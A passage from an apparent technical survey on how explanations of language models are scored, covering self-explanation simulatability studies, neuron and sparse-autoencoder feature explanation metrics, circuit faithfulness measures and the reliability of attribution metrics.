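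Another possible cause is that the models do not always answer the same question in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a single run is not conclusive evidence about faithfulness, because a model's outputs and explanations for the same input can vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question in their main experiment, so it is open to this objection.

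They estimated the size of the problem by running two models repeatedly and scoring an ideal predictor that always knows the most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with a measured gain of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Varying answers therefore account for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's, so the objection is right about individual cases but does not explain most of the failures.

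It is strongest when a model's explanation is that its choice was arbitrary. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that both options were equivalent and that it had picked one only because it had to. If that is true, the explanation is entirely faithful, but no predictor could use it to forecast a single answer. Testing the explanation would require collecting many answers to the same question to see whether the choice varies.

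### Pragmatic changes to a question

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations fixed and varied how they made the related questions. They started from yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge. Three sets of related questions came from language models. The other four used controlled changes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation:

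- Replacing a key term with a close relative, such as a synonym.
- Making a quantity stronger or weaker, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?".
- Adding background facts.
- Reversing something the question takes for granted.

Two language models acted as predictors. On average, explanations written after the answer raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 32 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 16. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer did about as well. Replacing a term often gave the largest gains for the weaker predictor, while changing a quantity was among the best changes for the stronger one. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

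The gains were far smaller for people. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to 350 related questions, with 700 judgments in each condition. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a net gain of 14 correct predictions, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. After reading that carrying mail was less dangerous than some other jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, misled by a detail that did not decide the model's answer.

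On the questions that people also answered, the model predictor agreed with the participants only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is weak support for using it in their place. The scoring may also have inflated the model predictors' gains. The weaker predictor's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5% on questions with added background, and Hong and Roth report separately how often the predictors guessed, so declined questions apparently counted as errors. Part of the gain could then come from the predictors being more willing to guess when given explanations. Hase and Bansal had ruled this out by making participants answer every question.

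Hong and Roth's predictors tended to repeat the model's original answer, whereas those of Mayne and colleagues expected too many changes. Explanations usually reduced the error in both experiments. This result favours the explanations, because if they merely anchored predictors to the original answer, they should have increased the error in Hong and Roth's experiment.

### Attributions and written reasons

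Researchers can also use simulatability to compare attributions with written explanations if they first turn the attributions into sentences. Hong and Roth did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) for three small language models that answer questions about a passage. They used an attribution method that perturbs parts of the passage, then inserted the top-ranked sentence or word into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution result as one fluent sentence.

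The related question was simply another question about the same passage, chosen at random from those in the dataset, and there were 1,204 pairs. GPT-5-mini predicted the model's answer. The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that matched it exactly, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
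| Top-ranked sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A quoted sentence helped much more than a single word, and more than the reasons a model wrote after answering. The fluent rewrite lost nearly all of the benefit, so how well an explanation reads may be a poor measure of its quality.

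Step-by-step reasoning helped most by far. But Llama's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other models, so about three quarters of its value was not specific to Llama. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task. The reasoning may also have leaked answers. In one published success, it states that the passage does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the related question asks when that office was founded. Given that statement, a predictor needs little insight into the model to expect it to decline to answer.

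A student test suggests that leakage is not the full explanation. Hong and Roth trained students as Pruthi and colleagues did, and only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved them. For the template sentences, the student test and the GPT-5-mini test gave weakly related or even opposite rankings. These comparisons use very few data points, since they cover only three models and two overlapping accuracy measures.

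The value of step-by-step reasoning varies between experiments. It was far better than reasons written afterwards in the passage questions, and about equal to them in Hong and Roth's earlier experiment. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' reasoning was less useful than their explanations addressed to the user. The reasoning traces averaged 722 words, more than five times the length of the explanations, which may have made the relevant factor harder to find.

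### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

These experiments use short, tidy questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts from real users' conversations. An investigating model reads 30 responses to the same prompt, picks out an odd behaviour, and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

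In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a computer program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), whose input names suggested a range that its arithmetic did not produce. The model gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

For each edit, a predictor judges a claim such as "renaming the inputs would change the answer". The claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues drop the cases in between. The labels come from repeated responses, so the objection to single-run scores is much weaker here.

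Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their behavior. Five predictors of different strengths then judged the claims with and without these explanations. Neither model's explanations improved the predictors' judgments. The researchers next trained both models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations, to teach them to name causes and the edits that reveal them. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. They helped weak predictors and made strong ones less accurate.

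Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model that judges a patient from a dozen listed features can name the ones that mattered, and the related question changes one or two of those features. Behaviour in a long conversation has many possible causes, and an explanation may be partly right without covering the edit being tested. Karvonen and colleagues also selected surprising behaviour, whose causes are presumably harder to state than those of routine answers. Strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore compatible with the gains on tables, but it shows that those gains may not carry over to the cases where people most want an explanation.

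The same experiments also tested the models' self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer directly whether an edit would change their behaviour, and both became much better at it. But each model, when trained on the other's data, predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did itself. They therefore found no sign of the privileged access that Mayne and colleagues inferred from an advantage of 2 to 4 points. Mayne and colleagues scored written explanations, whereas Karvonen and colleagues scored yes-or-no predictions after training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that any such advantage may be fragile or need more training data to appear.

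## Scoring explanations of neurons and circuits in language models, 2022 to 2026

Tests of written self-explanations use only a language model's answers. Researchers also explain the model's internal parts and score those explanations using the same two ideas, prediction and removal. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs a number, its activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). A learned feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Features are usually extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reproduces the model's activations using only a few of its own many units at a time. A circuit is a set of the model's components and connections that together perform a task.

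### Simulated activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. It writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
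2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of new excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The average score was only about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and about 1,000 neurons (0.33%) scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, described most of these well-explained neurons as not very interesting.

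Many neurons respond to several unrelated things that no short sentence can cover, which can lower the scores of their explanations. Bills and colleagues therefore searched one layer for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that these combinations averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. A higher average was expected because the search maximised the score directly.

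Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs. If $D$ is the average change this causes in the model's output, and $D_0$ is the change caused by replacing every activation with the neuron's mean, the score is $1 - D/D_0$. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that do no better than the mean. This test takes much more computation, so they mostly used the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. The correlation is still in use, for example in *NeuronScope* (2026).

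### Missed activations

A correlation depends mostly on the largest values. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions from its explanation are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The predictions miss one of the two tokens that activate the neuron, but the correlation is still 0.97.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything it describes and on nothing else. Only 64% of the examples that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the examples that activated it (recall). Within this high-scoring group, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the score from this test, so it did not help identify the better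 explanations.

Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five excerpts with strong activations and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the test almost never detects the mistake.

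Their own test may be too strict because it counts any activation above zero, however weak. Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the neurons as described. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt. This had little or no effect on the answers, which counts against using the explanation to decide which neuron to edit. The explanation may still be right about when the neuron activates, because other neurons may carry the same information.

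### Detection and fuzzing

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of learned features, so scoring explanations by predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and a text, and judges whether the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

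If a learned feature activates on "to" only after verbs of retreat, the explanation "the word 'to'" would score well in fuzzing because it picks out the right token. It would score badly in detection because almost every text contains the word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both methods.

With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 learned features would cost an estimated \$588 for detection and \$676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost \$3,600 if the judge predicted all activations at once, or \$18,700 if it went token by token. The cheaper scores matched human ratings about as well as simulation did. Across 81 explanations, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

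Because each judgment takes little compute, the test can include weak activations. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per learned feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 texts that did not activate it. Explanations written from only the strongest examples worked well for identifying non-activating texts but missed many of the weaker activations. A test restricted to the strongest activations would not have revealed these misses. When explanations were written from examples across the whole range, some became too broad to be informative.

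Some learned features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. One made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description of the input predicted when it was active. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues proposed strengthening the feature while the model writes, then measuring how much more likely a judge finds the explanation after reading the resulting text.

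### Reliability and shortcuts

These scores are supposed to help researchers compare autoencoders. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between learned features. A value of 1 is perfect, and values near 0 mean the scores hardly repeat. Each table cell gives results for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

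| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of activating texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation scores were not repeatable when a new sample of texts was drawn. On Pythia, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten best-explained learned features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance.

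Fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings, but its reliability was low throughout, even when only the wording changed. The two findings are compatible because this kind of reliability is also low when all the learned features have similar scores, which leaves few stable differences to detect.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a high fuzzing score is possible without any explanation. The software has to mark some tokens in the non-activating texts too, and in stored tests of GPT-2 it marked an average of 3.6 tokens in those texts and 1.9 in the activating texts. A rule that counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 new learned features, a rule that was not given that number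 still beat the models, by 90.2% to 84.4%.

The language models had probably not used this shortcut. When Chen marked both kinds of text in the same way, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The flaw therefore makes it hard to interpret a score of 84%, but it doesn't show that published rankings are wrong.

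A simulator can also score well by knowing which excerpts activate a neuron, without knowing which tokens do. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations, while giving every token the true average activation of its excerpt would score 0.288. Chen recommends reporting the real score alongside the best score possible without the explanation, which plays a similar role to random controls for attributions. Another useful control is to swap explanations between learned features. In Chen's test on ordinary text, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score depended on the content of the explanations.

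### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers test a proposed circuit mainly by removing parts of the model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

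To test the circuit, they switched off every attention head outside it. They did this by replacing each one's activation with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removes information about the repeated name but keeps the grammar. $F$ is the average gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and the wrong name. With $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $\setminus$ for "without", their three criteria are:

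- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small, so that the circuit alone does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every part $K$ of the circuit, so that the two still match after the same damage.
- Minimality: for every component $v$, there should be some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so that nothing in the circuit is superfluous.

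Suppose a model has two identical routes, A and B, and either one alone produces a gap of 4. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing A from both the circuit and the model lowers the circuit's gap to 0 while the model's stays at 4. Adding B makes the circuit complete. Both routes also pass the minimality test, because once either is removed, removing the other lowers the gap from 4 to 0.

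GPT-2 small has redundant heads for copying names. When Wang and colleagues switched off the main ones, the gap between the logits for the correct and incorrect names shrank by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead.

The full model's gap was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 smaller, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original gap. The circuit did worst on completeness. It appeared complete when randomly chosen parts $K$ were removed, but a deliberate search found parts whose removal made the circuit's gap differ from the model's by 3.09.

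A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that reduce the score of the right answer, differed from the full model by only 0.1. It would have scored higher than the more complete circuit if faithfulness were the only measure.

The explanation holds that the model finds the answer by identifying the name that is not repeated, so repeating that name too should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

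### How the rest of the network is switched off

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept this circuit fixed and varied the test. An evaluator can switch off whole components or only the connections between them, at every token or only at those the circuit leaves out. The evaluator can replace the original activation with an average or with the activation from one other sentence. Depending on these choices, the score of 87% rose above 100% or fell below 0%. Switching off connections at specific tokens, which best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median well over 100%.

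A circuit's score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores differed widely between sentences, so a good average partly reflected scores far above 100% offsetting scores far below it.

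Some of this variation is legitimate, because different replacements test different claims. Miller and colleagues used a tiny, hand-built model that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same there, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit, but it does count when the replacement is zero, which removes the position. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding programs on this model, using the first kind of replacement to find circuits and the second to define the right answer, and the programs seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three programs found the circuit perfectly.

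Zeros also bring back the off-distribution objection, since the rest of the network may never have received such values in training.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed these choices so that researchers could compare circuit-finding methods. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, using four language models. Activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from a fixed altered prompt. If $m$ is the resulting gap between the raw scores of two answers, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything switched off, then

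$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

With gaps of 5 for the full model, 1 for the switched-off model and 4 for the circuit, $f$ is 0.75. The score depends on how large the circuit is, so the benchmark measures $f$ at many sizes, where $k$ is the share of connections kept:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding parts that help with the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards matching the model, including parts that hurt its performance, and 0 is best. If $f$ is 0.5 for half the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

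These are some of the CMD results:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Colours, Llama 3.1 | Hard science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

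Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much replacing each connection's activation would change the model's answer. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, without testing the connection's effect. It did worse than random on two of these tasks.

The best methods score close to zero on the older tasks, which leaves little room for improvement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which the clearest gains were in CPR. Combining several methods raised CPR from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2's indirect-object task. A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so the score is a poor guide to how the model itself behaves.

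Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. They measured how often a method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. A variant of attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81. Measuring the exact effect of each connection, one at a time, scored 0.28, although this method had the lowest CMD on GPT-2's indirect-object task (0.02). The researchers suggest that the exact method scored poorly because it used fewer examples and ignored how connections act together.

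The benchmark's other half tests claims about what a learned feature represents. Suppose someone claims that a feature represents whether to carry a one in addition. The evaluator runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives the feature its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. On Llama 3.1, in each method's best layer, autoencoder features passed 55% of such tests, ordinary neurons 58%, and features trained specifically for the task 65%. Across the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found autoencoder features no better than neurons, although Paulo and colleagues had found those features much easier to explain in words.

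### Revisions to circuit scores in 2026

Standard settings make faithfulness scores comparable, but a worse circuit can still score higher than a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits from four discovery methods, each run 30 times per task. Some runs found a circuit that behaved better on new prompts but had a lower faithfulness score than a worse circuit. How often this happened depended on how the evaluator switched off the rest of the network, as Miller and colleagues' results would suggest.

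*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a score called "kill" to address the problem of backup components. Faithfulness is measured by switching off everything outside the circuit, and kill by switching off only the circuit. Kill equals 1 if switching off the circuit does as much damage as switching off all the components under study. In the example with two identical routes, a circuit containing only A would have perfect faithfulness and a kill score of 0. *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores circuits in six ways, including whether the result holds when the prompts are paraphrased.

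Rewording the prompts can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. In one comparison on GPT-2, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on indirect-object sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences.

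Some researchers now routinely include controls. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness in each of four models, then compares it with random connections. The random circuits scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Repeating the search on three different sets of examples produced circuits that shared at least 80% of their combined connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that an average can still hide failures on particular prompts. Many published circuits have also failed stricter tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour they are meant to explain.

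## Whether the measures agree with one another, 2020 to 2026

Two measures of the same property can disagree about the same explanations. In one example, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of a model's prediction that a short film review is positive. LIME's explanation came last on sufficiency, which tests whether the top-ranked words alone keep the model's score high, and the explanation from deleting single words came first. The two swapped places on another measure, the smallest share of top-ranked words whose removal changes the predicted class.

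Psychologists have a similar problem, since they can't check an anxiety test against a person's true level of anxiety. They distinguish reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) from validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. A scale that gives the same person a different reading every time can't be valid either, so checking reliability is useful even when the right answer is unknown.

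### Reliability tests from psychometrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested fidelity measures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for 10,000 test images using gradients, gradients times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition. As a control, they added an edge detector, which ignores the network. They scored the heatmaps with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's faithfulness estimate and with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), computed by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's mean value or random colours.

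In their analogy, each image is a rater who ranks the explanation methods. If a measure is reliable, the rankings should be similar from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha quantifies this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones about 0, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. These are the results without the edge detector, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC:

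| Measure | Mean value | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the whole experiment was 0.48, and that was with the edge detector included, which made the rankings more consistent.

A low alpha doesn't prove that the measure is at fault, because the images differ and one method may really be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks. But it shows that a method's average score doesn't reliably predict whether it will score higher than another method on the next image.

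Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the measures with each other across images. The rank correlation between the faithfulness estimate and most-relevant-first AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradients. Two versions of the same AOPC test that differed only in the replacement value had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77.

The positive correlations between the two removal orders, 0.11 to 0.77, may mean that the two tests disagree. A good explanation has a high AOPC in most-relevant-first order and a low one in least-relevant-first order. If Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw scores, a positive correlation means that explanations that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. This may happen because some images are easy to disrupt, whichever pixels the evaluator changes.

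The average scores conflicted too. When pixels were replaced in most-relevant-first order, gradients times input scored best with the mean value as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. In least-relevant-first order, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition beat both. The edge detector's output had nothing to do with the network, but it got one of the best fidelity scores because it ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one task, and they present the results only as evidence that these measures can be unreliable.

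### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan and colleagues tested whether measures can recognise a better explanation. They define the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

the probability that $F$ scores explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, they took $u$ from an established method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and gave the words in $v$ random attributions. They proved that if $u$ is the better one with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, this substitution changes the diagnosticity by less than $\varepsilon$.

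Chan and colleagues compared six measures on three text datasets by their diagnosticity, which is how often a measure scores a real explanation strictly above a random one. Comprehensiveness (how far the score drops when the top-ranked words are removed) and sufficiency had the highest diagnosticity and needed the least computation. Two measures based on correlations also did well but required running the model many more times. The two based on whether the predicted class changes did worst. One of these uses only the top-ranked word and returns 0 or 1, so the real and random explanations must often tie, and every tie lowers the diagnosticity.

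The measure with the highest diagnosticity in a comparison may still score low in absolute terms. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticities of 0.394 and 0.349 for normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The versions it proposes, which make fuller use of the attributions, averaged 0.529 and 0.462. Chance would give 0.5, though ties may again account for some of the shortfall.

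Random attributions are also an easy control, because a measure that separates them from real explanations may still fail to rank two real ones. The test may favour measures that delete words, such as comprehensiveness, because one of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations deletes single words. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the test to written explanations by editing the model, which gives researchers some control over which explanation is true of it.

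### MetaQuantus

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which tests a measure by changing the image or the model's weights. After a tiny change that doesn't alter the prediction, the measure's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay the same. After a change large enough to alter the prediction, the scores should change and get worse. Each of these four requirements yields a number from 0 to 1, and the meta-consistency score is the average of the four numbers.

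The table gives some of the results for three explanation methods on ImageNet. The last column gives two figures, the share of cases in which a method kept its rank after tiny changes to the image and the share in which it did so after tiny changes to the weights.

| Measure | Meta-consistency | Ranks unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Pixel flipping (a removal test) | 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
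| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.95 |

If three methods were ranked at random each time, a method would keep its rank one time in three. Rankings by the faithfulness correlation were no more stable than that, even though the changes were too small to affect the prediction. This measure removes random sets of features, and in this experiment it replaced them with random values, so much of the variation probably comes from its own sampling.

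The overall score is harder to interpret. Hedström and colleagues checked MetaQuantus with a fake measure that always returns the same scores. This measure passes both tests with tiny changes and fails both with large ones, so its meta-consistency is 0.5, slightly above that of the faithfulness correlation. Most real measures also cannot get a perfect score, because one of the four numbers is an average p-value, and p-values average about 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance.

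The tests with large changes also rest on a doubtful assumption, that a large change to the model should change a measure's score. An explainer may describe a model with scrambled weights just as accurately as it described the original. A valid fidelity measure should then give both explanations the same score, but MetaQuantus would rate the measure lower for doing so.

Hedström and colleagues also found that measures of the same property performed more similarly on the four tests than measures of different properties did. This is weak evidence that measures grouped under one property measure the same thing, because two measures can be equally steady under noise and still rank explanations in opposite orders. The researchers warn that reliability does not imply validity.

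### Quantus and OpenXAI

Two software toolkits have made these measures easier to run. Quantus, also from Hedström and colleagues, is a library of measures for any explanation that gives each feature a number. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) count 27 measures in Quantus, including nine for fidelity and four for stability. OpenXAI is a benchmark that supplies datasets, models and explanation methods along with the measures, so researchers can compare results from the same set-up.

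OpenXAI's two main fidelity measures are prediction gaps. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ features an explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr] \ \text{with noise added to } S_k,$$

$$\text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr] \ \text{with noise added to all the other features.}$$

PGI is the prediction gap on important features (higher is better), and PGU is the prediction gap on unimportant features (lower is better). OpenXAI reports the area under each curve as $k$ varies.

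For $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with $k = 1$ and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first has a PGI of 0.24 and a PGU of 0.23. One that ranks $x_2$ first is worse on both measures, with a PGI of 0.16 and a PGU of 0.29.

With shared code, two research groups can get the same number from the same explanation, but they still have to choose which measure to use and set the replacement value or the width of the noise. When Hedström and colleagues ran Quantus's versions of the faithfulness correlation and pixel flipping on three explanation methods, gradients ranked first on one measure and last on the other.

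A standard implementation can depend on assumptions about the data it was written for. Quantus's pixel-flipping code is written for images, so Pereira and colleagues had to reshape each row of a table into an image-like array to use it.

### Three measures that reverse one another

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity (the squared gap between expected and actual changes in the score), sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. Their example is a model with four features, each equal to 1 and set to 0 when removed. The intact input scores 20, and removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 5 for features 1 and 4, 6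 for features 3 and 4, and 7 for features 2 and 3.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

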